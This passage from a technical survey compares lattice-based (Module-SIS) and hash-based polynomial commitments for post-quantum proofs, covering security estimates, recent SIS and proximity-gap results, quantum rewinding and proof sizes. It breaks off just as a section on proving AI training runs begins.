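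### The schemes by assumption

| Assumption | Schemes | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Module-SIS | LaBRADOR, Greyhound, Hachi, Akita, Cini and colleagues (2024), SLAP (trusted setup) | The best studied of these assumptions |
| SIS or Module-SIS, with LWE or Module-LWE | Serval, Jindo | Also standard assumptions |
| vSIS | Grand Danois, *RoK, Paper, SISsors*, Cini, Lai and Malavolta (transparent version) | Hardness proof only for constant degree; weak instances over the integers |
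| Power-BASIS | Fenzi and colleagues (trusted setup) | Follows from Module-SIS for two entries, but not for the long vectors the scheme needs |
| BASIS | Wee and Wu's earlier commitments (trusted setup) | Follows from a matrix version of k-R-ISIS |
| Knowledge k-R-ISIS | The 2022 SNARK, Orbweaver, Cini, Lai and Malavolta (trusted version) | Almost certainly false; binding may survive |
| Knowledge assumption for LWE ciphertexts | Six SNARKs from 2018 to 2023 | False against quantum computers; no forged proofs |

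## How secure Module-SIS is, including against quantum provers

The schemes from LaBRADOR to Akita rely on the hardness of Module-SIS, so they could be broken if someone finds short solutions faster than designers expect. Even if Module-SIS is as hard as hoped, the security arguments might not hold against quantum provers, because the proofs rewind the prover, and a quantum computer generally cannot be rewound.

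### What a short vector costs

The integer vectors x with A·x = 0 (mod q) form a lattice, since adding or subtracting two of them gives another. The SIS problem is to find a short nonzero vector in this lattice. To estimate how hard Module-SIS is, designers ignore the polynomial ring structure and treat the problem as SIS over the integers, so a matrix with 7 rows over a ring whose elements have 64 coefficients gives 448 equations.

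The standard attack is a form of lattice reduction called BKZ. It starts from a basis of long vectors, finds the shortest vector in a block of b dimensions, uses it to improve the basis and moves on to the next block. Within each block it runs a sieve, which collects a large list of vectors and subtracts pairs that lie close together, because their differences are shorter. Fernandez (2026), in *Beyond LWE*, puts the best known sieves at about 2^(0.292b) steps on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.257b) on a quantum computer with a large quantum memory. Faster algorithms could exist.

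The block size determines a number δ slightly above 1, the root Hermite factor, which measures how good the result is. With n integer equations and m columns of the matrix, BKZ finds a vector of norm about

δ^m · q^(n/m).

Using more columns raises the first factor and lowers the second. Their product is smallest when the two are equal, where it is 2^(2√(n·log₂ q·log₂ δ)). Cini and colleagues use this formula and treat δ = 1.0044 as corresponding to 128 bits of security.

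The meaning of "128 bits" depends on the convention. Beullens and Seiler use a stricter one, Core-SVP, which counts only one run of the sieve on one block. Reaching 128 bits under Core-SVP means forcing the attacker to use blocks of 128/0.292 ≈ 438 dimensions, which corresponds to δ ≈ 1.0037. A δ of 1.0044 takes blocks of only about 346 dimensions, or 101 bits. Common estimates of the work that Core-SVP leaves out add about 30 bits, so 101 bits under Core-SVP and roughly 128 bits under the looser convention can describe the same attack.

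### An estimate for Greyhound

Take Greyhound with 2^30 coefficients and q near 2^32. The matrix for its outer commitments has height 7. With δ = 1.0044, the attacker's result depends on the number of columns as follows:

| Columns used | δ^m | q^(448/m) | Norm of the vector found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 81 | 20,700 | 1.7 million |
| 1,504 | 737 | 740 | 546,000 |
| 3,000 | 525,000 | 27 | 14 million |

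The commitment is therefore safe at this level if the security proof only needs Module-SIS to be hard for norms below 546,000.

Nguyen and Seiler's formulas predict that the vector an honest prover passes to LaBRADOR has a norm of about 127,000. Because of slack, LaBRADOR proves only that the norm is at most 2.07 times that, or 262,000. The difference between two such openings can have a norm of up to 524,000, which is just under the limit for height 7. The limit for height 6 is 205,000, so 7 is the smallest height that works.

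Slack reduces security from 120 Core-SVP bits to 102. If LaBRADOR could guarantee the honest norm, the attacker would need a vector of norm 254,000, which takes blocks of about 412 dimensions instead of 349. A cautious designer could make up for the loss by adding two rows, each of which adds only 0.25 KB to a commitment. The resulting height of 9 gives about 128 Core-SVP bits even against the quantum sieve.

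The inner commitments have height 18 because the gap between the honest norm and the guaranteed one is much wider:

| Vector | Growth | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One column of digits from an honest prover | – | 11,700 |
| Random combination of 1,329 columns | × 292 | 3.4 million |
| The same combination, as LaBRADOR guarantees it | × 4.9 | 16.8 million |
| Module-SIS solution from two weak openings | × 120 | 2.0 billion |

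The factor of 4.9 is larger than the slack of 2.07 because LaBRADOR receives the combination split into two digits and bounds only their total norm. A cheater could put all the permitted length into the upper digit, which is multiplied by 64. The factor of 120 assumes that Greyhound's challenges lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 15, as LaBRADOR's do.

With height 18 and δ = 1.0044, the limit is 1.6 billion, so by this rough count the inner commitment misses its target by three or four bits. A somewhat sharper norm bound would bring it up to the target. If the commitment only had to bind provers to columns as short as an honest prover's, a height of 5 would be enough.

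### Ajtai's guarantee at these sizes

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve random instances of SIS can also find a short basis for any lattice. So if finding a short basis is hard for even a few lattices, SIS must be hard for nearly all random matrices. Researchers later extended the result to Module-SIS, but there it covers only module lattices.

Ducas, Engelberts and Loyer (2025) point out in *Wagner's Algorithm Provably Runs in Subexponential Time for SIS^∞* that the theorem requires a norm bound β well below q, and that designers of practical schemes are often tempted to use parameters it doesn't cover. In the theorem's usual modern form, ignoring logarithmic factors, q must exceed β√n. A solver for SIS with bound β then finds lattice vectors within a factor of about β√n of the shortest possible.

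For Greyhound's inner commitments, β√n is about 70 billion, while q is about 4.3 billion, so the theorem does not apply. It does apply to the outer commitments, where β√n is about 11 million in dimension 448. But a desktop computer can get within that factor using BKZ with small blocks, so the theorem shows only that breaking the commitment is at least as hard as an easy problem.

Ajtai's result is good evidence that random matrices are the right choice and that SIS has no hidden structural flaw, but researchers estimate the number of bits of security from the attacks found so far.

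### Does ML-DSA rest on the same problem?

ML-DSA is the main quantum-resistant signature standard from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST published it in August 2024, after years of public scrutiny of Dilithium, the scheme it is based on. Nguyen and Seiler cite NIST's preference for lattices as a reason to build proof systems on them too. If ML-DSA and Greyhound relied on the hardness of the same problem, an attack that broke Greyhound's commitments would threaten much of the world's digital infrastructure, and many more people would be looking for such an attack.

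ML-DSA does need Module-SIS. As *Security Analysis of Integer Learning with Errors with Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes, it needs the assumption for strong unforgeability, which means that a forger cannot even produce a second signature for a message that already has one. But the instances are quite different:

| | ML-DSA, smallest version | Greyhound, outer | Greyhound, inner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
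| Modulus q | 8,380,417 (about 2^23) | About 2^32 | About 2^32 |
| Coefficients × height | 256 × 4 | 64 × 7 | 64 × 18 |
| Integer equations | 1,024 | 448 | 1,152 |
| Integer columns | 2,048 | About 8 million | About 6 million |
| Norm bound | 381,000 for each entry | 524,000 for the whole vector | 2.0 billion for the whole vector |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that ML-DSA limits the infinity norm (the size of the largest entry), whereas Greyhound limits the Euclidean norm (the ordinary length). A solution for ML-DSA may have 2,048 entries all near the limit, which gives it a length of about 17 million, twice q. In the Euclidean version, a bound of q or more would make the problem trivial, because (q, 0, …, 0) has length q and is always a solution.

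Ajtai's theorem does not cover ML-DSA. According to *No exponential quantum speedup for SIS^∞ anymore* (2025), the theorem covers the infinity-norm problem when the solution's entries stay below a constant, q is about n² log n, and there are about n log n columns. ML-DSA permits solution entries of up to q/22.

So ML-DSA's security is only partial evidence that the proof systems are secure. A much faster sieve would weaken both, and ML-DSA's users would notice. But an attack that exploits a large infinity norm could break ML-DSA without affecting Greyhound, and one that exploits millions of columns could break only Greyhound. ML-DSA's designers also estimate that its smallest version has 123 bits of Core-SVP security, about 20 more than the estimate above for Greyhound.

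### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Ducas and colleagues found the first algorithm for SIS that provably runs in subexponential time in n, for certain norms. It adapts a method David Wagner published in 2002. It starts with a long list of vectors whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and handles the equations in groups. For each group, it extends every vector with the entries needed to satisfy those equations. These new entries are usually large, so the algorithm sorts the vectors into buckets by the new entries' rounded values and subtracts pairs from the same bucket. The large entries nearly cancel, while the older entries at most double.

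Rounding lets errors build up, so the final vectors have entries of up to q divided by a power of log n. In the infinity norm, this solves a nontrivial problem of the kind ML-DSA depends on, but the algorithm is far slower than BKZ against ML-DSA's actual parameters. It threatens the proof systems even less, because breaking them requires a vector whose Euclidean length is below q. The simplified formula that Ducas and colleagues use to introduce the algorithm gives more than 2^700 steps for Greyhound's outer commitments.

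*Solving SIS in any norm via Gaussian sampling* (Bollauf, Pouly and Shen, 2026) gives a different algorithm, which works for any norm as long as the bound is below q/2. The attacker draws lattice vectors from a bell-shaped distribution until a nonzero one is short enough. The hard part was proving how often this happens. The method is at least 2^50 times faster than the Wagner-type algorithm against every security level of Dilithium, but it still does not break the scheme. Both of Greyhound's norm bounds are below q/2, so the algorithm applies to them in principle. However, its speedup against Dilithium is weak evidence of its running time against a Euclidean bound thousands of times smaller than q.

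Some schemes with small moduli have been broken in practice. In *Sharper and Closed-Form Attacks on SIS When Modulus Is Small*, Abapour (2026) forged a signature for a version of the Mitaka scheme in about 4.5 seconds and lowered the estimated cost of attacking a version of Falcon by a factor of 11. A variant of the attack for the infinity norm solved three Dilithium-type test problems in at most 1.6 seconds each. The targets had unusually small moduli, and standard ML-DSA was not among them. However, security against these attacks depends on the size of the modulus relative to the norm bound, so even a modulus of 2^32 may not be safe. In Greyhound's inner commitments, slack and weak openings raise the norm bound to almost half of the modulus q, so designers of proof systems should check this type of attack too.

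In 2021 Chen, Liu and Zhandry found a fast quantum algorithm for the infinity-norm SIS problem, for parameters that cryptography does not use. *No exponential quantum speedup for SIS^∞ anymore* gives fast classical algorithms for the same parameters, so quantum computers no longer have an exponential advantage there. The quantum algorithms that Anthropic announced in November 2026 target problems like Module-SIS, but at practical sizes they are slower than known attacks.

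Attackers have also tried to exploit the structure of the ring. Fernandez reviews quantum algorithms that find fairly short vectors in ideal lattices, which correspond to modules of rank 1. These vectors are still far too long to threaten deployed schemes, and Greyhound's matrices have heights of 7 and 18 rather than 1.

### If the dihedral coset problem fell

The most serious quantum scare of 2026 concerned the dihedral coset problem, not Module-SIS. In the dihedral coset problem, a quantum computer receives many states, each a superposition of two numbers that differ by the same hidden amount, and has to find that amount. In 2002 Oded Regev showed that a fast solution would also find the shortest vector in lattices where that vector is much shorter than all the others.

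On 6 August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose 1994 work inspired Shor's algorithm, published a draft that claimed a fast solution. Within days Daniel Apon found a gap in one of its lemmas, and a one-page counterexample followed. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then proved that the procedure discards too much information to recover the hidden amount, and checked their main bound by computer. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez concludes that his October reply does not remove the obstacle. A similar claim by Chen about LWE had failed in April 2024.

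The best algorithms that do work take about 2^(√log N) steps for numbers up to N, up to constants in the exponent. They don't help against lattices, because Regev's reduction turns a lattice of dimension n into a problem where log N is about n², so these algorithms still take exponential time in n.

According to Fernandez's survey, a genuine breakthrough would solve lattice problems for some polynomial approximation factors, and SIS for some norm bounds. Whether it would affect a deployed scheme depends on the scheme's parameters. For the ring and modulus of ML-KEM, NIST's lattice-based encryption standard, the bound in the known reduction for structured lattices does not guarantee an attack. Fernandez warns that this shows the limits of the known reductions and should not be taken as a safety margin.

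Fernandez also notes that solving the SIS problem behind a signature scheme removes its security proof but does not necessarily produce a forgery. A commitment has less protection, because anyone with a short solution x can write it as x = s − s′, where s and s′ are each about half as long as x. Then A·s = A·s′, so if s and s′ are short enough to pass the norm check, the prover can open one commitment in two ways. In Greyhound's outer commitments, solutions of norm up to about 250,000 would directly give two valid openings. Longer solutions, up to 524,000, would invalidate the security proof but might not help a prover cheat.

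### Rewinding a quantum prover

Systems built on Module-SIS need knowledge soundness against quantum provers, which the hardness of Module-SIS for quantum computers does not guarantee by itself. LaBRADOR's extractor rewinds the prover to collect answers to different challenges. Rewinding a classical prover only requires a copy of its memory. But the extractor cannot copy a quantum prover's unknown state, and reading the first answer is a measurement that may destroy what the prover needs to produce the second. A quantum prover might therefore be able to answer any single challenge but be unable to answer another one afterward.

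This gap in the security proof does not give a cheater a way to attack. It matters only if the developer has a quantum computer when it makes its proof. A regulator who received a proof in 2026, with a reliable timestamp, could still trust the classical security argument in 2040.

Closing the gap requires the commitment to be collapsing, which is a stronger property than binding. A commitment is collapsing if, when the prover's answer is a superposition of valid openings, no efficient quantum computer can tell whether the opening has been measured. The extractor can then read the whole answer, and the prover behaves as if the extractor had learned only whether the answer was valid. Ajtai commitments are collapsing if LWE is hard, which adds an assumption beyond Module-SIS.

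Learning whether an answer is valid still disturbs the prover a little. The extractor therefore estimates the prover's chance of success beforehand, then repairs the prover's state afterwards to restore that chance. The repaired state may differ from the original, but the prover can answer challenges about as well as before. Lai, Malavolta and Spooner devised the first quantum rewinding method for many-round protocols and applied it to lattice versions of Bulletproofs.

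Cini and colleagues combined these tools for their 2024 commitment, which they describe as the first polynomial commitment with a security proof against quantum adversaries. They had to deal with one more difficulty: a prover that remembers earlier questions might change its answers. Their extractor fixes its real questions in advance and hides them among dummy ones, so the prover's memory is of little use. They prove a knowledge error of

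ℓ·ξ/|S| + 1/p(λ),

where ℓ is the number of rounds, ξ is the number of separate challenges in each round, S is the set from which the verifier draws each challenge, λ is the security parameter and p is a polynomial.

The first term matches the error for classical provers. The second can be as small as any chosen 1/p(λ), but the extractor's running time grows with p and is polynomial only if the number of rounds stays constant. Asymptotically, this rules out every efficient cheater with a noticeable chance of success, but it does not establish 128-bit security for any particular parameters. The security proof covers the basic version of the scheme, whereas the proof sizes that Cini and colleagues report are for an optimised version over a polynomial ring.

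The Fiat–Shamir transform weakens the security guarantee further, because a quantum prover can hash many messages in superposition. Cini and colleagues use a general theorem that turns a non-interactive cheating prover with Q hash queries into an interactive one. With ℓ challenges, the success probability may drop by a factor of about Q^(2ℓ)/ℓ!. This loss is polynomial for constant ℓ, but with 2^64 queries and three challenges it is about 2^381. LaBRADOR has four challenges in each of seven rounds, and more in the last, so the same theorem would give a loss of roughly 2^3,500. The theorem is therefore useless for choosing LaBRADOR's parameters, though a specialised analysis might give a far smaller loss.

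Beullens and Seiler prove knowledge soundness for LaBRADOR only against classical provers, and Nguyen and Seiler do the same for Greyhound. The existing analysis of LaBRADOR after the Fiat–Shamir transform, in the work on aggregating Falcon signatures, does not settle whether it is secure against quantum provers. Claiming post-quantum security for LaBRADOR, Greyhound, Hachi, or Akita requires a quantum extractor as well as a hard Module-SIS instance.

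Greyhound's security proof may be the easiest to extend to quantum provers. Nguyen and Seiler prove that a fixed set of answers in its three-message core always yields the witness, which is the form of soundness that the theorem of Cini and colleagues requires. LaBRADOR's projection test fits the theorem less well because it guarantees shortness only with high probability over the random matrix. Cini and colleagues show how to get a bound from a fixed set of answers for a similar test, but this takes more answers than the matrix has columns.

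Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* that a broad class of interactive hash-based arguments is secure against quantum provers if the hash-based commitment is collapsing.

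## Lattice and hash-based proofs compared at equal security

Hash-based proofs need weaker assumptions than lattice proofs and have a stronger security argument against quantum provers, but they are larger. The size gap depends on the security level, and published figures for the two kinds are often for different levels. a16z crypto argues that many hash-based systems are less conservative than their reputation suggests, because they use specially designed hash functions, rely on unproven conjectures or aim for less than 128 bits of security.

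### How a hash-based proof works

The prover first encodes its data so that any change affects most of the result. For the polynomial f(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ from the Greyhound example, the prover replaces the four coefficients with the polynomial's values at 16 points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so changing one coefficient changes at least 13 of the 16 values. This encoding is a Reed–Solomon code, and its rate is the number of coefficients divided by the number of values, here 1/4.

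The prover then commits to the table with a hash tree. It hashes each value, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single 32-byte hash remains, which is the commitment. To reveal one value later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the top hash. The prover sends four neighbouring hashes for a table of 16 values and 32 for a table of 2^32.

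A cheating prover could fill the table with numbers that don't come from any polynomial of low degree, so the verifier has to test it. In FRI, the prover separates the even and odd powers of f:

f(x) = (1 + 3x²) + x·(2 + 4x²).

The verifier picks a random number, say 10. The prover merges the two parts into (1 + 3y) + 10·(2 + 4y) = 21 + 43y, where y = x², and commits to a table of this polynomial's values. The new polynomial has half as many coefficients and a table half as long.

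To check the merge at y = 4, the verifier asks for f(2) = 49 and f(−2) = −23. The even part is half their sum, 13, and the odd part is a quarter of their difference, 18. The new table's entry at y = 4 should therefore be 13 + 10·18 = 193, which matches 21 + 43·4. The prover keeps merging until the polynomial is short enough to send.

The same test can prove a value of f. To show that f(1) = 10, the prover runs it on (f(x) − 10)/(x − 1), which equals 4x² + 7x + 9. If the prover had claimed 11, the division would leave a remainder, and the table of quotients would agree with any polynomial of degree 2 at no more than three points. WHIR (Arnon, Chiesa, Fenzi and Yogev, 2024) combines merging with sum-check, so it handles multilinear polynomials directly.

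### What sets the proof size

The verifier checks only t random positions in a table. If no low-degree polynomial agrees with the table on more than a fraction a of its positions, all t checks pass with probability at most a^t. With a = 1/2, each check adds one bit of soundness, so 128 bits takes 128 checks.

A lower threshold a means fewer positions, but the designer must show that merging two bad tables almost never produces a good one. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes this guarantee, called a proximity gap. If enough of the combinations f + z·g are close to the code, then f and g are close to it too.

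For a code of rate ρ, designers have used three thresholds. The table shows what each would mean for a polynomial with 2^30 coefficients. The sizes are rough estimates for a protocol like WHIR, with an initial rate of 1/4 and 128-bit field elements:

| Threshold | Value for rate 1/4 | Positions in the first round | Whole proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1 + ρ)/2, the unique-decoding bound | 0.625 | 189 | 883 KB |
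| √ρ, the Johnson bound | 0.5 | 128 | 294 KB |
| ρ, known as capacity | 0.25 | 64 | 148 KB |

In this estimate, each round merges 16 coefficients into one but only halves the length of the table, so the rate falls by a factor of eight per round. At the Johnson bound, the second round needs only 52 positions and the sixth needs 16.

Hash paths take up 226 of the proof's 294 KB, with 7,244 hashes over all six rounds. The first round takes 144 KB, about half of the proof, because each of its 128 positions requires 28 hashes (896 bytes) and a group of 16 values (256 bytes). Real proofs can be somewhat smaller because paths share hashes near the top of the tree.

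### Speeds and sizes in 2025 and 2026

Recomputing a few thousand hashes is quick, and WHIR's reported verification times are a few hundred microseconds. For 2^30 coefficients, Greyhound takes 2.8 seconds to verify and Hachi about 0.22, so the best hash-based verifiers are hundreds of times faster than Hachi's. *LiLAC* presents a scheme that, for 2^30 coefficients over a 128-bit field, proves 2.8 times faster than WHIR, with 27% smaller proofs and 14% faster verification.

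Other designers accept larger proofs to speed up the prover. In *Bolt*, Gurkan, Novakovic and Rothblum (2026) replace the Reed–Solomon code with one that takes less work to compute. For 2^30 coefficients of 32 bits, Bolt commits three to four times faster than Reed–Solomon schemes, and its slower variant has proofs of about 2 MB. It is about 20% faster than Brakedown, with proofs 5 to 15 times smaller. Greyhound's proof for the same amount of data is nearly 40 times smaller than Bolt's.

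Bolt's prover does much less arithmetic than Greyhound's. A theoretical version of Bolt needs about three additions per coefficient, plus one pass of hashing over the data. Greyhound splits each coefficient into eight digits and multiplies them by 18 rows of a matrix, which takes about 144 multiplications per coefficient, not counting the transforms.

Lattices have an advantage on data that are mostly zeros, because an Ajtai commitment can skip the zeros, whereas the Reed–Solomon table of a sparse vector is usually full of nonzero values. Hash-based designs can recover part of this advantage by packing strings of bits into single elements of a binary field. According to Chowdhary, LayerZero's hash-based prover uses binary-field arithmetic, which suits sparse execution data.

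These figures come from different machines, and few tests cover both kinds of commitment. The fairest comparison is between Jindo and PIP-FRI, which the lattice prover won by a factor of about ten, but it is weak evidence about Bolt or WHIR. No published test appears to compare Akita with either of them on the same machine at the same security level. Jolt could make such a test possible, since its developers plan to support both lattices and hashes in the same zkVM.

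Hash-based zkVMs are already deployed and have been tested much more in practice than lattice-based ones. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) of the Ethereum Foundation reports that the time to prove an Ethereum block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds within nine months, and that zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a more recent trial of the zkVM OpenVM, which had produced more than 36,000 proofs of test-network blocks by late October. The trial used eight RTX 5090 graphics cards for each of two versions of Ethereum's software. These speeds can't be compared directly with Lattice Jolt's, which is measured in cycles per second on a laptop.

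Proving a training run would also require many machines to share the work. Guo, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *LigeSIS*, call commitments based on error-correcting codes notoriously difficult to distribute. Two machines cannot add their hash trees, so they must exchange large amounts of data. LigeSIS replaces the hash tree with a subset-sum hash, which adds up public random numbers selected by the bits of the input. These hashes can be added, so each machine can commit to its own part. On one machine LigeSIS is about as fast as WHIR, and with more machines its proving time falls almost in proportion. However, a subset-sum hash is essentially an Ajtai commitment to bits, so LigeSIS loses the advantage of relying only on an ordinary hash function.

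### Algebraic hashes

Recursive proof systems must prove the verifier's own work, which is largely hashing. SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes roughly 25,000 R1CS equations per hash, so the 7,244 hashes in the example would take about 180 million. Poseidon, a hash function built from additions and multiplications modulo a prime, takes a few hundred equations per hash, or about two million in total.

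The a16z crypto team considers this saving risky. Poseidon and similar functions have much more algebraic structure than SHA-256, and cryptographers have spent less time studying attacks on them. The team says it has no confidence in the security of these functions, although most deployed hash-based systems use them. It also says the Ethereum Foundation recently announced it was moving away from them.

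This criticism is fair for those deployments but not for hash-based proofs in general, because WHIR and Bolt can use any secure hash function. Poseidon is mostly unnecessary in a single proof without recursion. Binary fields also reduce the computation needed to prove ordinary hash functions, because these functions mostly manipulate bits.

a16z crypto points out that binary fields don't match the arithmetic of ordinary processors. Addition in a binary field has no carries, so 3 + 1 gives 2 instead of 4, and proving an ordinary multiplication takes a lot of extra work. For AI training, which consists mostly of multiplications and additions, this extra work could exceed the work saved on hashing.

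Lattice assumptions have their own risks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that relies on a different problem from Module-SIS. The post also describes a new attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the standard. Neither attack affects any system in use.

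### Which proximity gaps are true

Designers who assumed that proximity gaps hold up to capacity needed only half as many positions. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved this assumption in the forms that FRI and WHIR had used, along with a related conjecture behind DEEP-FRI, a variant of FRI. The paper proposed weaker versions that stop slightly short of capacity.

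Five months later, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simple counterexample for codes whose evaluation points are the roots of unity modulo a prime. Many deployed systems use such points because they allow fast transforms. The failure occurs within about 1/log n of capacity, where n is the length of the table.

a16z crypto is right that some of the strongest conjectures were false. A system that checks 64 positions at rate 1/4 would have 128 bits of soundness under the old conjecture, but the Johnson bound guarantees only 64. Its security could lie anywhere in between. Kadianakis gives the example of a system advertised at 100 bits that might have only 80.

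Mathematicians have since proved part of what designers had hoped for. In September 2026, Jeronimo proved that proximity gaps hold over prime fields up to any fixed distance from capacity, as Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*. The error bound is n raised to a power that depends on the distance from capacity, divided by the field size. Thaler co-authored another positive result, which gets slightly past the Johnson bound with an error of about n² divided by the field size. Thaler, Dao, Kominers and Zheng also ruled out a general bound of this type beyond the Johnson bound for certain tables over binary fields.

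In *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius*, Jo (2026) proves an error bound that grows with the sixth power of the number of coefficients. For 2^18 coefficients, this loses 108 bits of security, so getting the error below 2^-128 requires a field of almost 2^256 elements. The result moves the threshold by only a few positions in the whole table, which does not noticeably shorten a proof. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) survey these questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*, and the Ethereum Foundation has offered a Proximity Prize for progress on them.

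The Johnson bound, which holds for every field, is the cautious choice for now. Of the estimates above, 294 KB is therefore the fairest to compare with a lattice proof.

### Why the field size matters

Even below the Johnson bound, a few random challenges make a merged table look better than the tables it came from. Consider two tables with eight positions:

- f = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3)
- g = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1)

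The tables f and g are both zero at the first five positions. The merged table f + c·g is also zero at the sixth position when the challenge c is 1, at the seventh when c is 2, and at the eighth when c is 3. Each of these challenges gives the cheater one more position that looks right. The number of such challenges can grow in proportion to the table's length n, so the error is about n/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

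This explains a16z crypto's claim that hash-based proofs cannot reach 128 bits over a 128-bit field. For a billion steps, n is about 2^30, and

2^30 / 2^128 = 2^-98.

The loss is 30 bits, or 32 at rate 1/4, where the table is four times as long as the data. Sum-check with multilinear polynomials loses only about five bits because its error is about (log₂ n)/|F|, the formula a16z crypto uses for Lattice Jolt.

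The literature supports the figure for hash-based proofs. *On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes* (2026) notes that until 2025 the best proven error below the Johnson bound was about n²/|F|. That would leave only 68 of the 128 bits here. Ben-Sasson and colleagues then reduced the error to n/|F|, and a counterexample shows that an error of this order can be unavoidable.

But lattice commitments lose bits of security too. Greyhound's error bound is only about 2^-114. The formula log₂ n/|F| covers only sum-check, so it does not by itself give the security of a complete lattice proof.

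Chiesa and colleagues found a way around most of the loss in November 2026, two months after a16z crypto made its claim. Their verifier picks two random numbers, α and β, and the prover merges the tables as

f(x) + (α + βx)·g(x).

The multiplier now differs from position to position. One lucky position is still about as likely as before, but two lucky positions require α and β to satisfy two separate conditions, which happens with a probability of only about n²/|F|². With a million positions, the security proof can ignore a single lucky one with almost no loss, and the remaining error is then close to 1/|F| as long as |F| is at least n².

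For a table of 2^20 values over a 128-bit field, the proven error falls from 2^-108 to about 2^-122. GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and Chiesa and colleagues checked the main theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The check does not cover the variants in which both polynomials have the same degree. Using the method in a real system would also require analyzing how errors add up over many rounds.

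### What the repairs cost

A simpler remedy is a larger field. leanVM, a zkVM for Ethereum, uses a 192-bit binary field. With ordinary methods, multiplying 192-bit numbers takes nine word multiplications instead of four, a bit more than twice the work. In the estimate for 2^30 coefficients, the longer values would increase the proof from 294 to 328 KB. The error from merging would be about 2^-160, apart from constant factors.

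The prover can also use grinding, which requires it to find an input whose hash starts with a fixed number of zeros before it receives a challenge. With 20 zeros, an honest prover computes about a million hashes once per round, but a cheater has to do so for every attempt. Grinding then provides 20 bits of soundness that would otherwise come from the random positions, which reduces the proof to about 276 KB. With the method of Chiesa and colleagues, three to five bits of grinding would bring the merging error of each round below 2^-128 over a 128-bit field. In one of their small examples, a 136-bit field suffices where ordinary merging needs 160 bits, and the prover's message shrinks from 80 to 68 KB.

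The Ethereum Foundation's targets show that deployed systems had not reached 128 proven bits by the end of 2025, and also that its researchers consider this goal realistic. Kadianakis set three milestones for zkVMs:

- integration with soundcalc, a public program that estimates a system's security from its parameters and the latest known bounds, by the end of February 2026
- 100 proven bits with a final proof of at most 600 KB, by the end of May 2026
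- 128 proven bits with a final proof of at most 300 KB, by the end of 2026

In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) moved the last deadline to early December. They also asked each team for an argument that the whole system is secure, because parts that are sound separately can fail when combined.

The 300 KB target is close to the estimate for a single large commitment. Recursion makes the target easier to meet, because the final proof covers only the checking of other proofs. That statement is much smaller, so the prover can use a lower code rate and open fewer positions.

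### Both kinds at 128 bits

The lattice proof size also needs correcting, because Greyhound's outer commitments have an estimated 102 bits of security under the strict Core-SVP convention (see the previous section). Two more rows in each commitment would raise this to 128 bits and add roughly 7 KB, for a proof of about 60 KB. A hash-based proof with a 192-bit field, an ordinary hash function, proven bounds and 20 bits of grinding would be about 276 KB, which is still between four and five times as large.

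That difference matters more on a blockchain, where thousands of computers download every proof, than for a regulator who receives a single file. The regulator would also hardly notice the difference in verification time, unless the committed data were far larger than in these examples.

Memory may matter more to a developer. Storing 2^30 32-bit coefficients takes 4 GB. Encoding them at rate 1/4 produces a table that takes another 16 GB, and a hash tree over groups of 16 values adds 16 GB more. A prover can recompute parts of the table and tree instead of storing them, but this takes time. Greyhound's inner commitments for the same data take up about 6 MB. This supports a16z crypto's expectation that a hash-based Jolt would use memory less efficiently.

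Hash-based systems have a longer record but have still had serious bugs. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) describes one in SP1, a widely used zkVM. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe another in a library for OpenVM, outside the proof system.

In the table, the commitment schemes are for 2^30 coefficients, and a dash means that no comparable figure is available:

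| System | Assumption | Proof size | Prover | Verifier | Memory | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greyhound | Module-SIS, about 102 bits | 53 KB; about 60 KB at 128 bits | 132 s to commit and 41 s to prove, on one core | 2.8 s | Little beyond the data | Research code |
| Lattice Jolt with Akita | Module-SIS, 128-bit target | Under 100 KB | Over 2 million cycles per second on a laptop processor | – | 200 bytes per cycle | Released September 2026; alpha |
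| WHIR | Secure hash function; proven bounds | About 276 KB at 128 bits (estimate) | – | Under 1 ms | Several times the data | Published 2024; part of the Ethereum Foundation's suggested route to 128 bits |
| Bolt | Secure hash function | About 2 MB | Commits 3–4 times faster than Reed–Solomon schemes | – | – | Research code, CRYPTO 2026 |
| Deployed hash-based zkVMs | Often algebraic hashes; some use unproven conjectures | 200 to over 600 KB | Ethereum test block in 6–7 s on eight graphics cards (OpenVM) | – | – | In use, with public security targets |

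## A worked example: proving a training run with lattice commitments

No published proof of training appears to use a lattice commitment. Existing systems mainly use elliptic curves or hash functions and cover either small networks or single steps of fine-tuning.

### What researchers have proved so far

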